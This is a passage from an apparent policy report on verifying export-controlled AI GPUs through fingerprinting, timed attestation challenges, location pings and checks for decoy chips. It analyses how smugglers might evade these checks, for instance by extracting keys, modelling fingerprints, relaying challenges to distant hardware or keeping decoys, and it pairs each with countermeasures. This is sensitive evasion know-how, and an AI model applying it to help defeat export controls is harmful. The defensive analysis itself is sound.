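2. In the verification phase, a trusted server sends the GPU one of those seeds. The GPU runs the function and returns the fingerprint. The server compares it with the stored one and checks that the reply arrived in the expected time.

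The server uses each seed only once, so an attacker can't reuse old replies. However, it has to keep its list of unused seeds and their fingerprints secret. Anyone who stole the list could answer for every chip on it, whereas a leaked registry of public keys would do no harm.

### From web tracking to a race between core groups

GPU fingerprinting grew out of research on online privacy. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a web page could distinguish computers with identical hardware and software by timing small drawing tasks on different parts of the GPU. Among ten computers with the same Nvidia gaming GPU, the method identified the right one 95.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

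They also did a small transplant experiment with two computers. Swapping the hard drives left the fingerprints where they were, but when they swapped the processors, which contained the graphics units, the fingerprints moved too.

Laor and colleagues then built a faster prototype that made parts of the GPU race to acquire a shared lock and used the order in which they got it as the fingerprint. It was 98% accurate on a set of ten computers and took 150 milliseconds. In *LockedApart*, Laor and Oren later ran a similar race through a newer browser interface. On six identical machines, it was 16 times faster than the original drawing method and up to 1.5 times as accurate. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz, 2025) introduced a race to increment a shared counter, which Tee and Happel adapted for data-centre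 GPUs.

In Tee and Happel's version, one thread (a single stream of instructions) in each core group reads the counter and adds 1 to it. The GPU handles these requests one at a time, so the number each group reads is its place in the queue, counting from 0. Suppose there are three groups, and the second arrives first, followed by the third and then the first. The first group reads 2, the second reads 0 and the third reads 1. On another GPU, the same race might give 1, 0 and 2. Each GPU repeats the race many times and joins the results into one long fingerprint.

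The seed determines which thread in each group takes part and how long it waits before reading the counter. Both change from round to round, so a new seed produces a different series of races. In a separate test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, the fingerprints from different seeds were clearly distinct.

Tee and Happel measure the distance between two fingerprints by adding up the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. The distance between the two examples above is |2 − 1| + |0 − 0| + |1 − 2| = 2. Fingerprints from the same GPU are usually close together, though noise occasionally pushes them far apart.

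### The test on 24 GPUs

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the function on every GPU ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For every GPU and seed, they used eight runs for registration and two for verification, and combined the results across the possible ways of splitting the ten. They matched each verification fingerprint to the closest registered fingerprint with the same seed.

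| Fingerprints used for verification | Correct GPU identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
| The better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5–100% |

Guessing would have been right about 4% of the time. This is a strong result for software that needs no special hardware, particularly since Tee and Happel developed it by trial and error without detailed knowledge of the chip's internals. However, the confidence intervals make the result look somewhat more certain than it is. They match what one would get by treating all 480 runs, or 240 pairs of runs, as independent, but the runs came from only 24 GPUs. The intervals show how reliably the method recognised those GPUs and are a weaker guide to how it would perform on others.

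A working registry would need far more than two seeds. Checking a GPU daily for five years would use up about 1,800 seeds. At eight runs per seed, registration would take nearly 12 hours before the GPU was sold. Weekly checks would cut this to less than two hours, which seems acceptable for a $25,000 GPU.

### Accepting or rejecting a claimed identity

The test always included the right answer among 24 candidates, and the computer only had to pick the closest, so even a poor match would win if the other 23 were worse. In export control, a server must check whether a device in Johor is a particular GPU, when the real one may be in Shenzhen. The server needs a threshold, a maximum distance beyond which it rejects the match. If the threshold is too strict, the server will reject genuine GPUs on days when measurements are noisy, and if it is too loose, the server will accept substitutes. Tee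 and Happel did not set a threshold or measure either kind of error.

If the server wrongly rejected even 1% of honest replies, daily checks on 100,000 GPUs would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. Repeating each failed check would reduce this to ten if the errors were random noise, but would not help with a GPU whose fingerprint had permanently changed.

False matches are harder to measure with so few GPUs. The 24 H200s form 276 pairs. Even if no pair in the test looked alike, as many as 1% of all pairs of H200s might. Suppose one pair in 10,000 does. Then a GPU in the test would have only a 0.2% chance of resembling any of the other 23, but in a registry of 100,000 it would resemble about ten others. That error rate might be tolerable when a device claims one identity, since a random impostor would pass only once in 10,000 attempts. It would be a serious problem if inspectors found an unlabelled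 GPU and searched the whole registry for its owner.

Using several seeds should make GPUs easier to tell apart. If 1% of pairs looked alike on any one seed, and the results for different seeds were independent, only one pair in 100 million would look alike on all of four seeds. But two physically similar GPUs may well resemble each other on every seed, and only tests on many more GPUs can show how often that happens.

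Near-perfect results on ten or 24 devices are poor evidence of how a method will perform on thousands, and larger browser studies have found lower accuracy. The counter method of Hohentanner and colleagues identified the right device 70% of the time from a pool of 500. Laor and colleagues collected data from 2,550 volunteers' devices. In one test, after ten recording sessions per device, the closest match was correct only 9% of the time, compared with 0.05% for guessing. A data-centre method should do better, because browsers restrict access to the GPU and volunteers use their computers for other things.

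### Heat, restarts and age

A GPU registered at a factory has to produce the same fingerprint years later, in another country and at a higher temperature. Tee and Happel did not test whether transport, power cycling, temperature or age affects the fingerprint. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) explains that heat, supply voltage and ageing can change some of a PUF's output. Designers can compensate by lengthening the response and using only its most stable parts.

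Short tests suggest that timing maps are stable. Alpay and Alpay kept an RTX 5090 fully loaded for six hours, and its map barely changed. Alpay and Başaran found the same for an L40 over one hour, but the map's finer details depended on how busy the chip was. A classifier trained on an idle L40 could usually tell which core group had produced a set of timings. The classifier's accuracy fell to 8.5% when the chip was under load, and retraining under load raised it to 91.4%. A registry might therefore have to record each GPU both idle and busy.

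Accuracy also fell, to about 50%, when Laor and colleagues rebooted one set of ten computers, because some of the fingerprints changed. Their method ran in a browser, so the result may not apply to the counter race, but it shows why the effect of power cycling needs testing.

Registering new seeds whenever a GPU passed a check could compensate for slow ageing. However, a smuggler who fooled the server once could then register the impostor's fingerprints in place of the real GPU's.

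### Learning to imitate a chip

An attacker can defeat a PUF without copying the silicon. In a modelling attack, the attacker collects many challenge-response pairs, trains a machine-learning model on them, and uses it to predict responses to new challenges. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) recommends reporting how many pairs the attacker needs as well as how accurate the model becomes. A PUF that can be modelled from a thousand pairs is much weaker than one that requires a billion, even if the final accuracy is the same.

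According to *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2026), machine learning attacks on PUFs have consistently outpaced improvements in design, and designers of systems that use PUFs typically assume resistance to these attacks rather than demonstrate it. The PUFs attacked were purpose-built circuits, many of them simple. A race between more than a hundred core groups may be much harder to predict, but nobody has shown that it is.

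A GPU's owner is also unusually well placed to imitate its fingerprint. Some PUF systems can limit how many responses an outsider sees, but an owner can run the function continuously. At 2.9 seconds a run, that yields about 30,000 fingerprints a day, or 11 million a year. The imitation doesn't have to be exact, because the server has to tolerate some noise from genuine GPUs. It does have to be fast enough, but when a run takes seconds, the few extra milliseconds that reveal a distant chip are easier to hide.

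Tee and Happel acknowledge that their scheme is secure only if an attacker can neither simulate the GPU in time nor speed up the fingerprinting function. They suggest developing many such functions, so that a smuggler who had learned to imitate the known ones would still fear an unfamiliar one. The registry would have to run the unfamiliar functions on every GPU before sale and keep them secret until it used them.

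For now, a fingerprint is better used alongside a key than in place of one. *CPU-Auth* (2026) describes hardware fingerprints as inherently less secure than dedicated security hardware, but much cheaper and easier to deploy widely. If the server required both a signature and a matching fingerprint, a smuggler would have to extract the key and imitate the chip. Somebody who stole the registry's fingerprints would still need the key to impersonate a chip.

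### What a fingerprint adds against each substitution

A fingerprint is most useful against cloning. Copying a chip's key to other hardware does not reproduce the chip's fingerprint, so a smuggler would also need a good model of the original GPU or a fast connection to it.

The fingerprint should also expose an identity transplant that leaves only the GPU's security chip or board in Johor. Laor and colleagues' swap test supports this, because the fingerprint followed the processor into another computer. But nobody has tested whether an H200 keeps its fingerprint on a new board. If it does not, some honest repairs would require a new registration.

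Identifying a chip's model may be enough to catch a relabelled chip. Alpay and Alpay found that memory timings revealed the internal layout of different products. An H200's core groups fell into two sets of 66, a B200's into two sets of 74, and an older V100's showed no division. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes another model-level test, based on small rounding differences in arithmetic. Either test could help expose a weaker GPU registered as an H200, but neither would distinguish one H200 from another. The registry needs to run such a test before it creates the entry. Otherwise, it would record the weaker GPU's fingerprint as an H200's and accept that GPU in later checks.

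Fingerprinting cannot detect a decoy. The GPU in Johor is the registered one, so it gives the right fingerprint for every seed, however much computing the operator does on other chips.

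## Proving that a full accelerator is answering

Signing a ping with a GPU's device key takes so little computing that a smart card could do it. If a smuggler extracted the key from the die, a component the size of a coin could answer every ping from Johor while the GPU worked in Shenzhen. A device stripped of most of its memory would also pass if it still had its key.

Performance-bound attestation is meant to expose such stand-ins with a timed challenge. The verifier sends a task that a full accelerator can finish in, say, half a second, and rejects any answer that is wrong or late. The task should keep all the cores, registers (the small, fast stores beside the cores) and memory busy, because any part it leaves idle could be missing without affecting the result.

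The deadline matters because a slower machine can usually produce the same answer eventually. Some results differ slightly from one GPU to another, and *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (Boniardi, Bishop and Haire, 2025) reports that exact recomputation therefore fails as a check across different GPU machines. However, Gensyn's *Verde*, a system for checking machine-learning work done on strangers' computers, removes these differences by fixing the order of the arithmetic. Different devices then give identical results, so a correct answer is no evidence of which hardware produced it.

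### Checksums against the clock

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) reports the most detailed test of this kind on a data-centre GPU. It builds on earlier work that used timing to detect malicious software.

SWATT, published in 2004, has a small device compute a checksum over its whole memory, reading it in a pseudo-random order. Malware that has changed part of the memory must check every read and substitute the original contents where necessary, which takes extra time. SWATT is impractical for machines with large memories because it has to read all of the memory. Seshadri, Luk and colleagues' *Pioneer* (2005) used a function that computes a checksum mainly over its own code. They tuned it to one Intel processor, the Pentium IV Xeon, and used it to build a detector for malware hidden in the operating system. *VIPER* (2011) extended the approach to the firmware of devices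 attached to a computer, and tested it on a Netgear network adapter. Network adapters are difficult to check because they can get the answer from a faster computer elsewhere, which is known as a proxy attack.

*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) criticises SWATT and Pioneer as largely heuristic, because neither has a proven limit on how much extra work an attacker could hide. The same criticism applies to a test for accelerators. Its designer may believe that no weaker machine can finish in time, but someone may later find a faster way to do the calculation.

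### How SAGE works

Ivanov and colleagues wanted to let someone run a program safely on an Nvidia A100 even if malware controlled the server. Their verifier runs in an enclave, a protected area of the server's Intel processor. They set six requirements for the checksum function that it sends to the GPU:

1. The function must already be as fast as possible. Otherwise, an attacker could run a faster version and use the time saved to cheat.
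2. It must use as much of the GPU as possible, so that any other computation slows it down. If an attacker's code needs more registers than the GPU has left, the extra values go into shared memory, where each access takes about 30 clock cycles instead of 4.
3. Its running time must be predictable, so that the verifier can set a tight deadline.
4. The checksum must depend on a fresh random challenge, which prevents an attacker from preparing or replaying answers.
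5. Doing the operations in a different order must almost always give a different checksum, so that an attacker cannot rearrange them to save time.
6. The function must include some complexity specific to the hardware, such as reading memory at unpredictable addresses. An attacker who has altered part of the code then has to monitor every read.

A check runs as follows:

1. The verifier loads the function into the GPU's memory.
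2. It starts a clock and sends a separate random challenge for each of the GPU's core groups.
3. Each thread fills its registers with values derived from the challenge and starts a loop. On each pass it reads a pseudo-randomly chosen piece of the function's own code and mixes it into a running checksum with shifts and additions. A read can take 250 to 500 clock cycles, and the thread keeps calculating in the meantime so that an attacker has no idle time to use.
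4. The GPU adds up the checksums from all the threads and returns the total.
5. The verifier stops the clock and works out the same checksum itself. It accepts the GPU only if the answer was both correct and on time.
6. The verifier and the GPU then use the checksum as a short-lived secret while they agree on an encryption key. The GPU hashes the user's program so that the verifier can confirm nobody has changed it, and then runs it.

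### Results on the A100

The function ran more than 220,000 threads across the A100's 108 core groups and reached 99% of the GPU's theoretical peak. It averaged 0.4941 seconds for 100,000 passes through the loop, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the deadline 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds, and estimated that about 0.5% of honest runs would miss it.

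A simulated attack then added one do-nothing instruction to the 428 in the loop. The average time rose to 0.4977 seconds. The minimum was 0.4966 seconds, only 0.2 milliseconds over the deadline, but that was enough to detect the change.

That result comes from a version without one of SAGE's main protections, code that rewrites itself as it runs. The protection stops an attacker from running an altered copy of the function while computing the checksum over an intact one. With it, the A100 reached only 75% of its peak because the GPU kept waiting for new instructions. Another version brought the A100 back to 100%, but the verifier then needed 8 to 39 minutes to check one answer.

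The incomplete protection matters less for tracking chips than for detecting malware, because an export authority cares more about whether a full accelerator produced the checksum than about the exact code it ran. The added instruction slowed the A100 by only 0.7%, whereas a GPU with half the cores would take about twice as long. The authority could therefore set the deadline 5% above the average time. That margin is 27 standard deviations, so a genuine A100 in the same conditions would almost never miss the deadline by chance.

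Checking the answers also seems to take a manageable amount of computation. Without self-modifying code, the verifier, running on a server with two AMD processors, took 21.6 seconds to compute a checksum that the GPU had finished in half a second. At that speed, 25 such servers could check 100,000 GPUs once a day.

A more serious limitation for tracking is that the checksum uses little of the A100. It covers 512 kilobytes of data, while the A100 has at least 40 gigabytes of memory. It also leaves idle the tensor cores, the specialised units that do most of the matrix arithmetic in AI. An RTX 4090 gaming card has more core groups than an A100 (128 against 108) and runs them at a higher clock speed, so it might well meet the deadline if the function were rewritten for it.

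### Testing the memory and the tensor cores

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* tried four kinds of challenge that together cover more of the chip. It aimed to infer how heavily somebody is using a GPU when neither the GPU nor its server can be trusted, but the same challenges could help expose a stand-in.

In the memory test, the verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data. Later, at an unpredictable time, it sends a fresh random number, and the GPU must compute a hash that depends on that number and the stored data. In 550 trials, the GPU took at least 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's ordinary memory than when it was in the GPU's own. A stand-in without enough fast memory should show a similar delay. The data has to be random because an owner could compress anything with a pattern. Sending 60 GB to one GPU takes eight minutes over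 a one-gigabit-per-second line, so a registry could not replace the data very often.

The matrix test makes the tensor cores multiply two square matrices, A and B, each with *N* = 32,768 rows. The verifier does not have to repeat the whole calculation. To check that the answer C is correct, it picks a random vector *r* and tests whether

A(B*r*) = C*r*.

Each test takes about 3*N*² multiplications, compared with *N*³ for multiplying the matrices again, so five tests take about 1/2,200 of the work of redoing the multiplication. Each test has at least a one-half chance of catching a wrong answer, so five tests miss one at most 3% of the time. Because GPUs round their results, the verifier must allow for small differences.

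C has more than a billion entries, which is too much to send over the internet for every check. The GPU could instead send the root of a Merkle tree built from C's rows, then reveal a few rows that the verifier picks at random. nacicankaya proposed the same kind of commitment for TSMC's production records.

The third challenge is a hash puzzle like those used in cryptocurrency mining. The GPU tries random inputs until one gives a suitable result, so the time depends heavily on luck. About 5% of honest attempts take more than three times the average. Averaging the times of 100 puzzles reduces the spread to about 10% of the mean, which is enough to recognise a device that is half as fast. The fourth challenge, a verifiable delay function, is a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. Its running time varies much less, and the GPU can run many chains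 side by side.

| Challenge | Parts of the GPU it uses most | Main weakness for tracking |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE's checksum | Ordinary cores and registers | Leaves nearly all the memory and the tensor cores untested |
| Hash puzzle | Ordinary cores and some memory | Needs many rounds because of luck |
| Delay functions | Ordinary cores | Leave the tensor cores untested |
| Matrix multiplication | Tensor cores | Several machines can share the work |
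| Memory test | Up to 60 GB of fast memory | The verifier has to supply a lot of data beforehand |

A registry would probably need to combine the matrix and memory tests, because an accelerator's value for AI comes from both fast matrix arithmetic and large, fast memory. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* does not set formal deadlines or measure how often the tests would wrongly pass or fail a GPU. It also acknowledges that one H100 can pass the tests in place of another.

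### When the owner answers over the internet

SAGE relies on three assumptions that tracking would break.

The first is that the verifier is in the same machine as the GPU. Messages between them take about half a microsecond, so a deadline 2.3 milliseconds above the average is realistic. Network delay between Johor and Singapore could easily vary by that much, so a distant verifier would have to allow more time. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Johor, so sending a challenge there and getting the answer back takes at least 26 milliseconds. A verifier inside the server would easily detect that delay. A distant verifier with a 5% allowance accepts delays of up to 25 milliseconds, so a slightly faster GPU in Shenzhen could answer in time.

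An authority could try to restore this assumption by running the verifier in an enclave on the owner's server. But Ivanov and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the processor that contains the enclave, and an owner in Johor would have years to attempt one. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* points out that researchers have repeatedly broken Intel and AMD enclaves.

SAGE also assumes that the verifier knows the GPU's exact model, number of cores, memory layout and clock speed. A registry records which model should hold a given key, but the test is meant to check whether that model is really there. The owner can change the clock speed, too. Running an A100 5% faster would cut about 24 milliseconds from SAGE's half-second task, which is more than the 20 milliseconds a signal needs to travel from Singapore to Hainan and back. An honest owner who slowed the GPU down to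 save electricity might fail the test.

Finally, SAGE assumes that no faster GPU is available to help. In a server with different GPUs, it starts with the fastest one so that an attacker cannot use it to answer for a slower one. But an unsupervised owner can pass the challenge to a newer GPU in another building or country. The owner could also split the work among several cheaper cards, because SAGE gives each of the 108 core groups its own challenge and combines the results only at the end. Designers could make this harder by requiring the pieces to exchange data constantly, because ordinary network cables between machines are much slower than an H100's own memory, which it can read at more than 3 terabytes per second.

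The other seven GPUs in the Johor server could also be helpers. If the verifier challenges the eight keys one after another, a single working GPU could answer for all of them once the owner had extracted the other seven keys. With one-second challenges spread evenly over the day, one GPU could cover 86,400 keys. The verifier should therefore challenge every GPU at a site simultaneously, and preferably all of the owner's sites at once. This takes little computing time, since challenging 100,000 GPUs for one second a day uses about 28 GPU-hours daily.

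### Why one message cannot measure both speed and distance

It is tempting to combine the performance test with the ping by timing how long the answer to a hard challenge takes to arrive. The trouble is that the verifier cannot tell computing time from travel time. If a task takes *T* milliseconds and its running time varies by a fraction *v*, the uncertainty in the distance is

100 × *v* × *T* kilometres.

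The fingerprint run that Tee and Happel tested takes 2.9 seconds. If this time varied by 1%, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 km. That is more than the distance from Johor to Shenzhen, so the test could not distinguish the two places. Tee and Happel do not report how much the running time varied, but they warn that an owner could hide a move in such variation.

The running time of SAGE's function varies much less, with a standard deviation equivalent to about 90 km. That helps only if the hardware is what the verifier expects. On the 2.9-second task, a machine 1.5 times as fast would save almost a second, enough to answer from anywhere on Earth.

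A shorter task would reduce the error. A 1% variation in a 10-millisecond task adds only 10 km. But an H100 needs about 24 milliseconds just to read its 80 GB of memory once, and at least 70 milliseconds to multiply the two large matrices. A task short enough to give a precise distance would therefore leave much of the GPU untested.

The distance test and the performance test therefore need separate messages. The ping should require almost no computing, so that nearly all the delay comes from the signal's travel. The performance test can have a longer deadline, because it is meant to detect missing hardware.

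### Tying the ping to the work

Separating the messages gives the owner a new way to cheat. A small device in Johor with the GPU's key could answer the ping itself, forward the hard challenge to Shenzhen, and sign the answer when it came back. The signature would be valid, but would show only that the holder of the key had received the right answer.

*Catching the Cuckoo* (2017) analyses a similar trick against ordinary computers, in which an impostor forwards a user's challenges to a genuine security chip elsewhere and passes back its signature. The key holder in Johor would borrow computing power rather than a signature.

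Alpay and Alpay argue that their timing map closes this gap by tying the network reply to one GPU. However, the location probes for their B200 went to an open network port on the rented machine, and a separate program measured the GPU. The certificate joins the two records with a hash, which can show that nobody has altered them since but not that the GPU was behind that port.

Putting the challenge in the GPU's own firmware would create a stronger link. The security processor on the die would receive the verifier's random number, give the task to the cores on the same die, read the result directly from them and sign it. It would not sign an answer supplied from outside. The attestation key that Gu and colleagues describe would help enforce this, because a GPU whose firmware had been altered to accept outside answers would sign with a different key. As long as nobody could extract the keys,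 a signed answer would show that this particular die had done the work.

This still fails if somebody does extract the keys. The owner could keep one copy in Johor for the pings and another in Shenzhen to sign the results. To prevent this, the verifier can make the pings part of the calculation:

1. The GPU starts a long calculation in which every step depends on the one before.
2. The landmark server in Singapore sends a random number. The GPU immediately returns its current intermediate result, and the server uses the travel time to bound the distance.
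3. The GPU mixes the random number into the calculation, so that every later result depends on it.
4. The server sends another number 20 milliseconds later, and keeps doing so until the calculation ends.
5. The GPU signs a record of the whole exchange. The verifier then checks that each intermediate result reflects the previous random number and about 20 milliseconds of work at full speed.

If the small device is in Johor and the calculation is running in Shenzhen, a new random number takes at least 13 milliseconds to reach Shenzhen, and any result based on it takes at least another 13 to come back. With requests 20 milliseconds apart, the device cannot have the right result by the time the next request arrives, however fast the computer in Shenzhen is. With requests 50 milliseconds apart, the computer in Shenzhen would have up to 24 milliseconds to do 50 milliseconds of work, so it could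 succeed if it were slightly more than twice as fast. The interval should therefore be shorter than the round trip to the nearest place where the computing must not happen.

Neither Ivanov and colleagues nor *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* tested such a scheme. The scheme would need a calculation that uses the whole GPU, produces meaningful intermediate results every few milliseconds and still takes little computation to verify. A sudden network delay could also make an honest GPU fail a round, so the verifier would have to tolerate a few late replies.

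The scheme would not stop a full accelerator near Johor from answering with an extracted key. But if the verifier challenged every key at once, the owner would need roughly one accelerator's worth of computing near Johor for each GPU that had gone to China. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, renting a substitute all year would cost about $17,500, or 70% of the price of a $25,000 GPU. The owner could pay less by renting only around the time of a test, so tests should come at unpredictable times.

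### Fake GPUs on rental networks

Some companies already have to test hardware they cannot inspect. They rent out GPUs belonging to many owners, some of them anonymous, and an owner can earn more by exaggerating what hardware they have connected.

The largest reported attempt involved io.net, whose suppliers expected rewards tied to its planned cryptocurrency. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* quotes a post in which io.net's chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, said that about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect to the network in April 2024. Shadid was replying to critics who doubted the company's figures for available GPUs, so he had a reason to blame outsiders. According to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*, the methods included virtual GPUs, which imitate hardware in software, and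 leaked user IDs that let people display machines that did not exist.

Around the same time, io.net exposed fake suppliers by sending demanding jobs to the ones it suspected and banning those that could not finish, according to notes from a question session in IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*. The fakes failed because they had no processing power behind them. Checking a signature or a list of model names would not necessarily have exposed them.

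The company's documentation page *Proof of Work* describes a regular version of this test. Every hour, each device has to solve a hash puzzle and show that it has as much memory as its owner claims. The test checks memory separately because devices with different amounts of it can solve puzzles at similar speeds. The page warns that a correctly configured device may occasionally fail through bad luck. It also tells suppliers to expect up to 15 minutes of load an hour, which would be far too much for a data centre training a model.

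Chutes, another rental network, times a series of matrix multiplications to estimate a GPU's speed and memory. It also derives an encryption key from a random challenge and the GPU's UUID, and says this ties the connection to the verified hardware. This looks like weak protection against a dishonest owner, who could copy the UUID and might be able to forward the work to another machine. For greater assurance, Chutes offers a separate service that also requires signed attestation from the GPU and the server's processor.

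These networks are good evidence that people will offer fake GPUs in large numbers when it pays, and that a demanding task can expose a fake with no accelerator behind it. They are much weaker evidence about a smuggler who has extracted a key and arranged for a real GPU to help. None of these sources reports what share of fakes went undetected.

### How long a passed test stays valid

Passing the test shows only what hardware was available at that moment. *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*, from the research organisation MITRE, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to attacks that exploit the gap between checking a system and using it. SAGE narrows this gap by starting the user's program directly from the function it has just verified. An export authority has no such program to run, so an owner could pass the test at noon and put the GPU on a four-hour flight to Hong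 Kong that evening.

More frequent tests leave less time for this. TAO Daily's *Nodexo Unveils Proof of GPU v3, Transitions from Subsidies to Demand-Driven Compute* reports that the rental network Nodexo now typically validates a GPU's computing capability within one to two minutes. A GPU that passes every test may still do almost anything between tests. Finding out what it does requires other evidence, such as the electric current that *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses to check an operator's declared work.

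## Detecting registered chips that are kept as decoys

A genuine accelerator in its registered place will pass a ping, a fingerprint check, a timed challenge and an inspector's visit, even if its owner keeps it only as a decoy. It is not obvious why anyone would want such a decoy, because it costs as much as the chip it might hide, while a dummy costs little more than a metal case and a sticker.

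### When a decoy is worth its price

Suppose the cloud company in Johor sends one of its eight registered GPUs to Shenzhen and buys a ninth to replace it. The ninth has its own device key, so it cannot sign for the missing one. If the registry tracked only labels, the company could move the old label onto the new GPU, but it would gain nothing. If the ninth GPU is also registered, its own entry would then have no matching device. If it is unregistered, the company could have sent it to Shenzhen instead and kept the original eight.

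A decoy therefore cannot conceal the diversion of a registered chip. It can only help conceal unregistered chips or justify buying more chips.

Cover is useful because many unregistered chips already exist. No registry will ping the chips that smugglers have taken into China. A company that trained a model on some of them might have to explain where it got the computing power, and it could point to a registered cluster in Malaysia.

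Decoys can also make a buyer look like a growing business. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has always closely watched how the company allocates chips among its cloud customers, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*. A site full of working GPUs makes the next order look like an ordinary expansion, and the new GPUs could then be diverted before anyone registers them. The tactic fails if the manufacturer registers every GPU before selling it and the buyer has to bring it online by a deadline, because the diverted GPUs would be listed but never come online, however busy the old ones were.

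Keeping a GPU idle as a decoy also costs its owner the rent it could earn, about $17,500 a year at $2 an hour. That is a heavy cost if each decoy hides one GPU, but if each hides ten, the cost is only $1,750 per hidden GPU. Decoys therefore make sense only when a few of them can hide many other chips.

The owner could instead rent the registered GPUs to real customers. The GPUs would no longer be decoys, but the rental income would cover their cost and they would still make the company look compliant. A smuggler working for profit would probably prefer this. Pure decoys seem more likely where customers are scarce or a government is paying.

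A related trick is to pass an audit with chips and then ship them elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* mentions an accusation that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek did this with GPUs by setting up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia. Chips that leave after an audit are not decoys, and regular pings would expose their departure.

### Signals a verifier could compare

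To find a decoy, a verifier has to look for evidence of what the registered chips are doing and check whether that activity fits the rest of the owner's business.

| Signal | Who holds the data | How an owner could fake it | Innocent reason for an odd reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation reported by the chips | The operator, and any monitoring service it reports to | Run pointless work | Few customers, or jobs waiting for data |
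| Rack and site power | The operator or landlord, and the electricity supplier | Run pointless work, or heaters | Delayed installation, or chips slowed to save electricity |
| Cooling | The operator or landlord | Produce heat in any other way | Weather, or a cooling plant shared with other tenants |
| Network traffic | The operator and its internet provider | Send meaningless data back and forth | Training that needs little contact with the outside |
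| Customer invoices | The operator, its customers, banks and tax offices | Bill a shell company | In-house work, prepaid contracts or free trials |
| Staffing | The operator and landlord | Hire people to be present | Remote management, or technicians supplied by the landlord |
| Declared workloads | The operator and its customers | Describe work that never happened | Secrecy about unreleased products, or cancelled projects |

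The first signal, utilisation, is the easiest to collect and among the easiest to fake. Nvidia's usual utilisation figure is the share of time that any program was running on the GPU, so a trivial program can push it close to 100%. If the GPU signed the figure, the owner could not alter it, but the signature would not show whether the work had a purpose.

Cooling measurements add little to power readings. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so a site that draws 5 megawatts (MW) has to remove about 5 MW of heat. A mismatch could expose a false power reading, but a match provides no more information about what the chips are doing than the power meter does.

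Staffing and network traffic are even weaker evidence. A tenant with a tiny office can have thousands of GPUs that the landlord's technicians look after. A cluster that is training a model moves huge amounts of data between its own GPUs but may exchange little with the internet for weeks.

### The electricity cost of looking busy

Suppose a company keeps 8,000 registered GPUs as decoys. At 700 watts each, they draw 5.6 MW under full load. Running them on pointless work all year takes

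5.6 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 49,000 megawatt-hours.

At an assumed electricity price of $80 per megawatt-hour, that costs about $3.9 million. The GPUs cost $200 million at $25,000 each, so running them as decoys for a year adds about 2%.

The table compares this with other things that might be in the racks, assuming that an idle GPU draws 75 watts. It leaves out the rest of each server.

| In the racks | Power | Electricity per year |
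|---|---|---|
| 8,000 dummies | None | None |
| 8,000 idle GPUs | 0.6 MW | $0.4 million |
| 8,000 GPUs doing pointless work | 5.6 MW | $3.9 million |
| 8,000 GPUs working for customers | Up to 5.6 MW | Up to $3.9 million |

The true electricity bill would be higher, because processors, fans and cooling also use power. If a server with eight GPUs draws 10 kilowatts and the site needs another 30% for cooling and losses, the total is 13 MW and the bill is $9.1 million, which is still less than 5% of the price of the GPUs.

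The hardware price is probably too low for newer chips. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a customs value of about $787 million for 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or nearly $45,000 each. At that price, 8,000 chips would cost about $359 million. Newer chips also use more electricity, so the ratio between electricity and hardware costs may not change much.

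Electricity therefore costs too little to deter anyone who can afford the decoys. The owner loses more in rent, $140 million a year for 8,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each, but loses it whether the decoys are idle or running pointless work.

A power check can catch dummies and idle stock if the meter covers only the racks in question. Otherwise, the owner could use heaters to make up the missing power draw. A verifier could rule out heaters by sending a demanding challenge to 1,000 of the GPUs at an unexpected moment. If the GPUs had been idle, their total power draw should rise by about 0.6 MW within seconds. If they had been busy, it would barely change, but some other job should slow down or stop.

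A check on how much power chips use will miss decoys that are kept busy with pointless work. The pattern of power use over time might, in principle, distinguish such work from real training. Scher and Thiergart think classifying work by power consumption alone would probably be difficult if a state were trying to deceive the verifier. It might be feasible, they think, if temporary access to the operator's code gave the verifier correctly labelled examples to compare with later readings. But an owner could defeat even a good classifier by repeating an old training run, because the power pattern would be that of real training.

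### Why idle chips prove little

Honest owners also leave expensive GPUs idle, so idleness alone doesn't prove that a chip is a decoy. The GPUs on the University of Illinois's Delta system, for example, were busy only about half the time.

Commercial owners may simply lack customers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported in November 2026 that a sudden oversupply was testing the assumption that demand for Nvidia's chips was insatiable. An operator who had bought GPUs a year earlier might have nobody to rent them to.

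Others have GPUs they have not yet installed. Zitron (2026), in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, estimates that more than $200 billion of GPUs are in warehouses. Zitron is an outspoken critic of the AI industry, and the figure may be far too high. But even a tenth of it would be $20 billion, more than four times the value of everything that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling, imported in its first three years.

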